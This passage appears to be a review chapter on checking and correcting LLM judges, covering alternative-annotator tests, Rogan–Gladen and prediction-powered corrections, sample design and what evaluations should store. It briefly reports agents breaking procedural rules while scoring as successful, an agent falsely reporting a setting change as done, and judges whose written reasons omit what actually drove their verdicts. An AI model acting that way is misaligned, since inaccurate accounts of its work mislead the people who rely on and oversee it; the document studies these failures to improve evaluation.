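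Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, a companion paper on the ordering agent, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe 238 automated tests that use no language model. They disabled seven parts of the agent, one at a time, and each time the tests for that part failed far more often. They then restored two real faults from the agent's history, and the tests detected neither.

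The tests also did not cover the part of the agent that turns a customer's "confirm" into an order. An attempt to stop the agent from placing unconfirmed orders had once also stopped it from placing confirmed ones in about half of the conversations. The judge's overall results barely changed, and the team found the fault only when people read the conversations.

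## When a judge may stand in for experts, and how to correct its figures

People found the ordering agent's worst faults only by reading the conversations, but few teams can pay experts to read everything. Teams need to know which codes a judge may assign in place of an expert, and how to correct its totals. A kappa value alone is not enough to answer either question. Statisticians have developed methods for both, all of which require a small sample coded by experts.

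### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from the idea that a researcher may use a model if it is at least as good a choice as hiring one more annotator of the same kind. Their procedure, the alt-test, has five steps:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
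2. The researcher sets one person aside, say A. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as A.
3. The researcher counts how often the model did at least as well as A ($\rho^f$) and how often A did at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
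5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, and a judge code 100 turns. Measured against B and C, the judge and A do equally well on 80 turns, the judge does better on 8 and A does better on 12. The judge does at least as well as A on 88 turns, so $\rho^f$ is 0.88, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92, so $\rho^h$ is 0.92. The judge is therefore 4 points behind, give or take about 9. It wins against A with a margin of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues use when the annotators are experts, but not with the 0.1 they use for crowdworkers.

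The margin is largest for experts because their time costs the most. That makes sense for a budget, but teams usually hire experts when mistakes would be serious, so the test is most lenient in those cases. Calderon and colleagues suggest that high-stakes fields could require the model to win against more than half of the annotators. A smaller margin would address the problem more directly.

They ran the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some prompt, but the results depended on what people were rating. In one dataset, experts rated ten qualities of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity, but there were four qualities on which no model passed. A judge therefore needs a separate test for each code.

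### What a passing judge can still get wrong

The test uses the remaining annotators as its standard, so a mistake that they and the judge share counts as a correct label. A judge can also pass and still overstate a rate by several points, because the test does not account for the direction of errors. The result applies only to annotators and conversations like those in the sample.

Rare codes are a more serious problem. Suppose a code applies to 5 of 100 turns and three experts agree on every turn. A judge that never applies the code does as well as each expert on 95 turns and worse on 5. It trails by 5 percentage points, give or take about 4, so it passes even with the margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels. For a safety code, a team should use that variant or set a separate minimum for recall.

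*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that avoids this failure. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the alpha with the model's label has to stay above 0.56 in at least 95% of the resamples. When experts agree perfectly, the allowed increase is zero, and a judge that never marks anything fails.

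The new test doesn't require a record of who gave each label, so it suits projects where many people each code a few conversations. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 datasets. One set of photographs also had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

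The margin grows as people disagree more, so a weak judge can pass when the human labels are mostly noise. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The psychiatrists' alpha for boundaries was −0.20, so a pass on that scale would not have been evidence that a judge could stand in for them.

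### Correcting a total with the judge's error rates

A judge that fails these tests may still help to estimate a total, provided its errors are known. Suppose a code truly applies to a share $\theta$ of turns. The judge finds a share of these equal to its sensitivity, or recall. Its specificity is the share of the other turns that it correctly leaves unmarked. The rate it reports is therefore

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec}).$$

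Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1) + (1-\text{spec})$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.75:

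| Rate the judge reports | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.35 / 0.75 | 46.7% |
| 20% | 0.15 / 0.75 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.05 / 0.75 | 6.7% |
| 6% | 0.01 / 0.75 | 1.3% |
| 4% | −0.01 / 0.75 | −1.3% |

This judge overstates rates below 20%, where false alarms outnumber misses, and understates rates above 20%. The corrected rate can be negative because the judge would mark 5% of turns even if the code applied to none of them. If it marks only 4%, either chance has lowered the figure or its specificity on these conversations is above 95%. Rounding a negative rate up to zero would hide this discrepancy.

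For rare codes, the corrected rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. If the judge reports a rate of 6%, the corrected rate is 2.6% with a specificity of 0.96 and 0% with a specificity of 0.94. Measuring a specificity near 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 expert-coded negatives, and coding that many turns already gives a good estimate of the rate without the judge.

The correction fails when the judge flags nothing, as in the ordering agent's release check. The numerator is then the specificity minus 1, which is never above zero, however many defects there are. The correction also needs a sensitivity measured in the same unit as the reported rate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the correction by turning a reported defect rate of 10% into a true rate of 29% to 56%. But their sensitivity is the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of defective conversations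 or turns, so they treat the result as a rough indication.

### Correcting a total with a random expert sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a judge marks 30% of 10,000 turns. Experts code another 400 turns, chosen at random from the same conversations, and mark 24% of them. The judge marks 31% of those 400. It has overstated the rate by 7 points where the experts could check it, so the estimate for the whole is 30 − 7 = 23%. In symbols,

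$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde f_i}_{\text{judge, } N \text{ unchecked turns}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j)}_{\text{judge minus experts, } n \text{ checked turns}}$$

where $f$ is the judge's label, $Y$ is the experts' label and 1 means yes. If the checked turns are a random sample, the second term is on average exactly the judge's error, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise.

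The precision depends on how often the judge and the experts differ. If they differ on 15% of the 400 turns, the figures already given determine the whole table:

| | Experts yes | Experts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge yes | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Judge no | 16 | 260 | 276 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

The experts' labels have a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The difference between judge and experts is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.1451. The judge's labels on the 10,000 turns have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is therefore

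$$\frac{0.1451}{400} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000} = 0.000384.$$

A researcher would need 0.1824 / 0.000384, or about 475, labels to get the same precision from experts alone, so using the judge adds the equivalent of only 75 expert labels.

The gain is small because the method applies the judge's full correction even though the judge is noisy. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by adding a weight $\lambda$:

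$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{unchecked}} - p_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the experts' rate, and the two values of $p$ are the judge's rates on the unchecked and checked turns. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and with $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method. The best weight is the covariance of the judge's and experts' labels, divided by the variance of the judge's labels and by $1 + n/N$. Both mark 20% of the checked turns, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.31 × 0.24 = 0.1256. The variance of the judge's labels there is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.2139, and

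$$\lambda = \frac{0.1256}{1.04 \times 0.2139} \approx 0.56.$$

The estimate is then 24 + 0.56 × (30 − 31), or 23.4%. Its variance is (0.1824 − 0.56 × 0.1256) / 400, or about 0.00028, so it is as precise as an estimate from about 650 expert labels.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use the same data. The table gives a sensitivity of 80/96 and a specificity of 260/304.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error | Equivalent expert labels |
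|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30% | ±0.9 points | none, because the bias remains |
| Experts alone | 24% | ±4.2 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22.5% | ±5.2 | about 255 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 23% | ±3.8 | about 475 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 23.4% | ±3.3 | about 650 |

The judge's own figure has the smallest margin of error but is the furthest from the other estimates, which is why a large number of automated labels can be so misleading. Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the experts' labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't directly use the fact that the experts marked 24% of a random sample.

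One important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it still works when the code's rate in the expert sample differs from its rate in the conversations being measured, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the team reuses its 400 labels on new conversations in which the true rate is 5%. The judge would report about 18%. Subtracting the old 7 points leaves about 11%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 5%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where their estimator was the only one of five that stayed unbiased when the rates differed.

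### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted version if it uses a random expert sample and yes/no labels from the judge. The gain also has a ceiling. Even with unlimited judge labels, the expert sample can become worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' labels. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.40, so the 400 labels can never be worth more than about 670. Running the judge on a million turns instead of 10,000 would add the equivalent of about 20 expert labels.

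Dorner and colleagues found that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can at most quadruple that value.

The same limit applies to rare codes, because swapping yes and no leaves the correlation unchanged. When experts mark 5% of turns, a program that always answers no agrees with them on 95%, and a judge must exceed that rate before it can save more than half of the labels. The judge in the opening section that flagged 60 turns in 1,000 agreed with the experts on exactly 95%. With that judge, 400 expert labels could be equivalent to at most about 550.

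Real savings were often smaller than the limit. On a multiple-choice test, the gain reached a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it never did. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat in the same experiments. The models tested are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. Newer judges save more only where their labels correlate better with the experts'. Judges can also save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

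The Rogan–Gladen correction is worthwhile only with an even better judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on positives and negatives must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the experts' labels alone. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 improves on the experts' labels only for codes that apply to about 12% to 68% of turns. None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the formula's condition for any chatbot's win rate, although the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, came close.

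A team can use these formulas to decide how many turns the experts should code. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this and warns that treating a judge's labels as if they came from experts makes a study look more precise than it is. In the example, reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,750 expert labels without the judge and about 1,100 with it. The judge saves a worthwhile amount of expert labeling but does not remove the need for it.

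### When the errors differ between systems

Developers often want to know which of two chatbots is better, not what each one's exact rate is. A constant error would cancel out in such a comparison, but a judge's errors often depend on the chatbot. Suppose two tutors give away the answer at different rates, and the judge misses more cases from Tutor B because its replies are longer:

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
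|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 14% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rate the judge reports | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Corrected with a shared sensitivity of 0.70 | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| Corrected with each tutor's own sensitivity | 10% | 14% |

The judge ranks the tutors in the wrong order. Correcting both figures with the same error rates can't fix this, because the formula makes the same linear adjustment to each and keeps their order. It only widens the false gap, from 2.2 points to 3.4. Each tutor needs its own expert sample, so that its figure can be corrected with the judge's error rates for that tutor.

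Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which a judge reverses a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so A scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of 95. A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of items can still reverse a ranking, because it may score one system up to 5 points too high and another up to 5 points too low. Only a difference of more than 10 points is certain to put two systems in the right order.

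In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures judge quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is also the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison on real data, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe, since a small sample can miss a real difference.

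AutoMISC's errors on reflections, which changed direction between chatbot and human sessions, would distort a comparison in the same way.

### Correcting individual scores

All these corrections apply to overall figures. After subtracting 7 percentage points from a rate, a developer still doesn't know which turns the judge mislabelled. A developer can also correct individual scores if the judge's errors follow a simple pattern. For example, if the judge always scores one point higher than the experts, subtracting one point makes every score match theirs.

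*MELISSA* (2025) applies this idea to 100 technical interviews that an AI system conducted and experts annotated. The method divides each interview into parts, has a model score them, and learns from the human ratings how to correct the scores. The correction alone reduced the error by more than half, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did better with it than Claude 3.5 did without it. The researchers conclude that models find it harder to use a rating scale the way experts do than to tell good interviews from bad ones.

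The comparison between the models is uneven because only one had the correction, but it still shows that a few expert ratings can help more than using a more expensive judge. A second step, in which a model audited the scores, gave mixed results and often made good scores worse. This kind of correction would not have helped the empathy judge detect dismissed emotions, because its scores contained little information about which replies were dismissive.

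### Drawing the expert sample

The simplest sound design for prediction-powered inference is to draw a separate random sample for each system from the conversations that the judge labels. The experts should code these samples without seeing the judge's labels, and the researcher must not change the judge once the samples are drawn. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. A team that tunes the judge's prompt on the 400 labels therefore needs a separate sample for the correction.

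Turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 400 of them may contain much less information than 400 unrelated turns. If the intraclass correlation within conversations is 0.2, ten turns from each of 40 conversations contain about as much information as 140 unrelated ones. Coding a few turns from each of many conversations is therefore better. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole conversations, or whole users where a few people wrote most of the messages.

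A random sample finds few cases of a rare code. The researcher can instead choose turns by the judge's label, say 200 that it marked and 200 that it didn't, and weight the results by how common each group is. In the example, experts would confirm about 64.5% of the marked turns and find the code in 5.8% of the unmarked ones, so the estimate is

$$0.30 \times 0.645 + 0.70 \times 0.058 \approx 23.4\%.$$

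This design makes the 400 labels worth about 750, more than the ceiling of 670, which applies only to random samples. But an even split isn't always best. For the judge that flagged 60 turns in 1,000, the best use of 400 labels is to check about 70 flagged turns and 330 unflagged ones, because most of the uncertainty is about what the judge missed. Even then, the experts would probably find only about seven misses.

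A sample chosen this way gives a wrong estimate of the judge's sensitivity unless the researcher weights it, as the half-flagged sample from the delusion logs did. Putting that estimate into the Rogan–Gladen formula would carry the error into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues calculate the best mix of positives and negatives for their method. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and a reported rate of 10%, the best mix is about 4.5 negatives for each positive, compared with 14 in a random sample. But nobody knows which turns are positive until experts have coded them, so the calculation helps mainly when expert-coded turns already exist.

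### When more than one label is defensible

Every correction moves the judge's total towards the total the experts' labels would give, but for some turns the experts have good reasons to disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, so when people disagree, the corrected figure depends on that rule. The alt-test has a similar bias, as Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label.

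Omar and colleagues simulated this with two groups of annotators who had different correct answers for each item. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They propose two variants of the test for researchers who want to preserve such differences. One is run separately within each group. The other fails a model if it makes the labels noticeably more consistent than people's own, since that would hide real variation.

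The first variant needs at least three people per group for every item. The study of three psychiatrists had only one for each outlook, so the variant can't be run on their ratings. A team that expects principled disagreement has to recruit enough experts for each group. The second variant needs no groups, but it measures only the amount of disagreement, so a model could pass by disagreeing at random.

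Prediction-powered inference can handle split opinions because $Y$ doesn't have to be 0 or 1. If two of three experts mark a turn, $Y$ can be 0.67, and the corrected figure is the average share of experts who would mark a turn. This counts the minority's votes but still produces one number. When experts hold different standards, a team can correct the judge's total separately for each standard and report, for instance, that 10% of replies overstep the chatbot's role according to one clinician and 60% according to another.

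## What each kind of evaluation keeps as evidence

These corrections compare experts' labels with a judge's labels on the same turns, so they work only if the team has kept both. Many teams keep far less, sometimes one number per conversation. The kind of evaluation and the records saved with the result determine what later readers can find out.

### One conversation, five records

In an invented conversation, a customer asks a furniture shop's assistant to move a sofa delivery from Thursday to Saturday (turn 1). The assistant replies, "You picked Thursday yourself, but I can change it. I'll tell you about any fee before I do" (turn 2). It then correctly answers the customer's questions about which times are free and whether the drivers will carry the sofa upstairs (turns 3 to 6). The customer chooses the morning (turn 7). In turn 8, its third turn after the promise, the assistant writes,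 "Done! Saturday, 8 to 12. The £15 change fee is on your card." The sofa arrives on Saturday morning, as requested.

The conversation contains a slightly rude remark, a broken promise and a successful outcome. Five evaluations might leave these records:

| Evaluation | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Experts code each turn | Turn 2, "blames the customer": A mild, B absent, settled as mild. Turn 8, "breaks an earlier promise" (turn 2): A and B serious |
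| A judge gives one overall score | 8 out of 10 |
| A judge checks a list of criteria | "Polite": not met ("You picked Thursday yourself"). "Tells the customer about any fee": met ("The £15 change fee"). "Books the chosen slot": met |
| A judge chooses between two conversations | Conversation 1 is better than conversation 2 |
| A program checks the final result | Pass: delivery booked for Saturday, 8 to 12 |

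Only the experts recorded the broken promise. The judge with the list had a criterion about fees, but the assistant met it by mentioning the fee after charging it. The criterion "Tells the customer about any fee before charging it" would have caught the fault, but someone has to think of such wording in advance, as HealthBench's physicians had to. Someone also has to think of the experts' codes in advance, and a judge could fill those in too. The differences in the next table therefore come mostly from the form of the record, not from who does the rating.

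| Can a later reader find: | Turn codes | Overall score | Criteria | Choice | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where the fault is? | yes | no | roughly, from the quotations | no | no |
| the words behind the label? | yes, by looking up the turn | no | yes, if the judge quoted them | no | no |
| how serious it was? | yes, if the code is graded | not separately | only as points fixed in advance | only relative to the other conversation | no |
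| the order of events? | yes | no | only if a criterion asks about it | no | no |

Any of the five records can include who or what did the rating. But the team keeps a record of the disagreement about turn 2 only if it stores A's and B's original labels as well as the settled one. An average would hide the disagreement, as it would have hidden the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. A single run of an LLM judge gives only one label, so a team needs repeated runs or a second judge to find out how stable that label is.

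Codebooks also change, and a team can merge old labels but can't split them without rereading the transcript. If the shop later wants to separate blame from sarcasm, somebody has to reread turn 2. Any of the five evaluations allows this, but only if the transcript survives. A judge's notes can also be relabeled if their text is kept. The ordering agent's judge misfiled nearly all its bug notes under brand voice, but the researchers could still sort them again.

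### ABC-Eval: turn labels against overall ratings

Before LLM judges came into use, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had crowdworkers evaluate the same 400 conversations in four ways. 46 undergraduates had held the conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 turns each. The researchers' new method, ABC-Eval, has 16 yes/no labels for each chatbot turn, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier or ignores what the user just said. For the other three methods, crowdworkers judged eight broader qualities, such as consistency and relevance, by rating each turn from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5, or choosing between two conversations.

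The crowdworkers weren't specialists, but they had to qualify before they could assign the yes/no labels. They labeled three practice conversations, got an explanation of their mistakes after each, and could get at most one or two turns wrong in the third.

A second person evaluated 100 of the conversations again. Agreement was higher for most of the yes/no labels than for most of the ratings and choices. Together, the labels also did best at predicting how the students who had talked to the chatbots rated the quality of the conversations. Finch and colleagues then counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could tell apart at the usual 5% significance level. Averaging their counts gives this comparison:

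| Method | Measures | Average number of pairs told apart | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels for each turn | 16 | 3.3 | 15.2 (final set of labels only) |
| Ratings of each turn | 8 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Choice between two conversations | 8 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Evaluating individual turns distinguished more pairs of chatbots than evaluating whole conversations, but on average the yes/no labels did no better than the turn ratings. The labels did do better on contradictions. The self-contradiction label distinguished five pairs, while the consistency rating distinguished two, whether people rated turns or whole conversations. Some of this advantage may come from the statistical tests, which compared proportions of turns for the yes/no labels even though turns from the same conversation resemble each other.

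The labels are also more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. Finch and colleagues used them to find that the chatbots violated common sense in about 15% to 20% of their turns and ignored the user in about 10%. An average rating of 3.5 wouldn't show either problem. They still recommend rating whole conversations to measure overall quality, because it is quick and robust. Their chatbots date from 2021, and current ones probably make many of these mistakes less often, so evaluators today would need to label more conversations to detect a difference between two systems.

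Stored turn labels can also serve purposes nobody planned. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) reused the ABC-Eval labels for 1,634 chatbot turns to test language models as annotators, without collecting new human labels.

### High scores and unfinished tasks

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) scored the same dialogues in two ways and got two different rankings. Nine agents each worked through 2,620 problems using simulated online services. A simulated user made a vague request, answered the agent's questions and then made two follow-up requests. One model, gpt-oss, did all the judging. It scored each dialogue against a five-criterion rubric that included consistency, efficiency and correctness, and separately decided whether the agent had resolved each request.

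| Agent | Rubric score | Rank | Requests resolved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.23. With so few agents, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. But ranking the agents by the share of requests resolved gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of dialogues with all three requests resolved, with a correlation of 0.97, so noise in the success scores alone doesn't explain the mismatch with the rubric.

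In one problem, the user wants to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the service returns a list of brands that stops at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests, so it resolved none of them, but it scored 0.925 on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It resolved all three requests and scored 0.60. A company may prefer an agent that gives up or one that answers without a source, depending on what the agent is for. It would need the transcript to see which of the two happened, because neither score shows this.

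The separate rubric scores and the published prompts make it possible to look for the cause of the mismatch, which the overall scores alone would not. Leaving out efficiency and keeping the other weights raises the rank correlation with resolved requests from 0.23 to 0.52. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.60. The prompts include a rule that an agent gets full marks for efficiency if it never used a tool, even if it should have. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28% of first requests without calling any service, far more than any other agent, so this rule may have raised its efficiency score, though the agent should have lost marks for relevance in the same cases.

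The success verdicts in *ToolTurns* are a model's opinion (the judge agreed with people on them at a kappa of 0.68). A program that inspects the final result avoids such errors but doesn't check how the agent reached that result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on such a test and found that 48 of them (83%) had broken at least one procedural rule. Many of these violations were probably trivial. In 128 of 140 runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which broke the rules but needn't have affected the customer. Failing to disclose a fee is more serious, and the same check would miss it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success" and points out that a success after 20 turns also counts the same as one after 3.

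The opposite error occurs in *OfficePrism* (2026), where a user asked an agent to switch off an automatic email reply. The agent sent the setting "False" as text, and the software treats any text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the returned value and the time of the update. Experts and judges reading that conversation would have had no reason to mark it down, because only a check of the stored setting revealed the failure.

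### What a judge's written reason can show

A *ToolTurns* dialogue about cryptocurrency shows that a judge's written reason can be useful even when it is wrong. The agent looked up a user's wallet and correctly reported the balances the service returned. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a second service returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge marked this request as failed, saying the agent had "fabricated" the balances.

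The judge had received only the part of the dialogue for the current request. A reader with the whole transcript can find the figures in the earlier part and see that the accusation is false. The verdict may still be right, since the agent never mentioned that the two services disagreed. The error was easy to find because the written reason contained a specific claim that a reader could check against the transcript.

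Gholami and colleagues found words such as "fabricated" in the judge's reasons for 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. This increase is consistent with the missing turns causing false accusations, but agents may also invent more as a dialogue goes on.

The reason a judge gives doesn't show how it arrived at its label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers and explain the choice. They added invented information about the answers, for instance that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped it and asked again. On factual questions, GPT-4o was 30 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it carried the newer date, yet none of its reasons mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and again no reason mentioned the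 date. Qwen3 shifted by 32 points on the factual questions even though 57% of its reasons mentioned the date.

These models are older, and the researchers asked for brief reasons, which may leave out real causes. Newer judges may be harder to mislead. Still, anyone who read only the reasons would have missed most of the effect.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a judge analyses the evidence first but gives a verdict that doesn't follow from its analysis. Judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, which could favour neither side. Some ruled for one side although the evidence was mixed, and in most of these cases the judge's own list contained the evidence against its verdict.

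A team can make reasons easier to check by requiring quotations. The consistency prompt in *ToolTurns* requires the judge to quote both the earlier statement and the later one that contradicts it. For the sofa delivery, these would be "I'll tell you about any fee before I do" and "The £15 change fee is on your card". A program can confirm that both sentences appear in the transcript in that order, and an expert can decide in seconds whether they conflict. To find out whether the remark about Thursday caused the low politeness mark, someone has to delete the remark and rerun the judge, several times if its answers vary.

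### Judges that read and experts who listened

A transcript can be a poor record of a spoken conversation. For *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations between pairs of voice models, some of them in roles such as doctor and patient. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each speaker stayed in its role by reading the text the models produced alongside their speech. Five human experts answered the same question for 140 speakers from 100 conversations, but they listened to the recordings, with automatic subtitles.

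The judge agreed with the experts' majority on 89.3% of the speakers, while the experts agreed with each other on 77% to 88%. The comparison with a majority again favours the judge. The judge and the experts could also answer "partly", which is counted as "yes" in the 89.3%. The experts chose "partly" 40% less often than the judge did, so agreement was lower when it was counted as a separate answer.

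In about 5% of sessions with one of the models, Raon-SpeechChat, the text was a coherent conversation but the voice spoke fluent nonsense about something else. A judge reading the text would have rated a conversation that the other speaker never heard. Kim and colleagues ran speech recognition on the audio to find these sessions and recorded them again.

The experts' sample still contained 11 cases in which speech and text differed, and the judge agreed with the experts on 10 of them. This is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 59% to nearly 100%, and the re-recording had probably removed the worst cases. The study gives some support to judging these models from text, but only because the researchers kept the audio and checked it.

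An accurate transcript can still attribute words to the wrong speaker. One set of counselling recordings used in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) had lost its separate audio track for each speaker, and software had assigned 16.1% of the segments to the wrong person. Correcting the speaker labels raised the correlation between the automated scores and the experts' ratings from 0.40 to 0.49. The labels matter for judging because a question from a counsellor means something different from a question from a client.

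### What to store for an audit

An auditor should be able to start from a published rate and work back to the turns behind it. That requires more than the transcripts:

| What to store | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The transcript, with speakers, times, tool calls and final records | Recoding, and checking whether "Done!" was true |
| The version of the codebook or criteria | Separating a change in the chatbot from a change in a definition |
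| The exact prompt, including which turns the judge saw | Recognising errors caused by missing context |
| The judge's exact version and settings | Repeating the run, or knowing that it can't be repeated |
| The judge's raw answer and how a program turned it into a label | Finding answers that the program misread or replaced |
| Each rater's own label from before any discussion | Measuring disagreement and applying a different voting rule |
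| The expert-coded sample and how the team drew it | Correcting the judge's totals with the right weights |

Teams can easily forget to keep the judge's raw answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ask researchers to log how their program reads a judge's answer and what it does when it can't. In one test for *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to detect changes in a judge, a content filter blocked the judge's answer on 3 of 1,498 items, and the researchers substituted earlier scores. Three items hardly matter in that test, but in an evaluation of suicide-risk conversations, a filter might block the judge's answers on the most serious ones, and substituted scores would hide that.

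### When a judge model is replaced

Companies retire models, and teams switch to newer judges. After a switch, a chatbot's score can rise or fall although the chatbot is the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals, keeping the proposals and the prompt fixed. Each pair of versions changed in a different way:

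- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was on average only slightly stricter than Gemma 3. But it was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific reason for each one, so a reader of the reasons would have noticed nothing wrong.

The new version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals that scored in the top 30%. Part of this is ordinary variation, since the group also changes somewhat when the same version is run a second time. Beyond that variation, the change of version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

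Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items before a team switches judges. If the scores collapse onto one value, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the items' ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, the team has to rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If the scores only move up or down together, a correction is enough. The items have to come from the team's own field because a judge's performance can vary by field. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, could still tell good computer code from bad.

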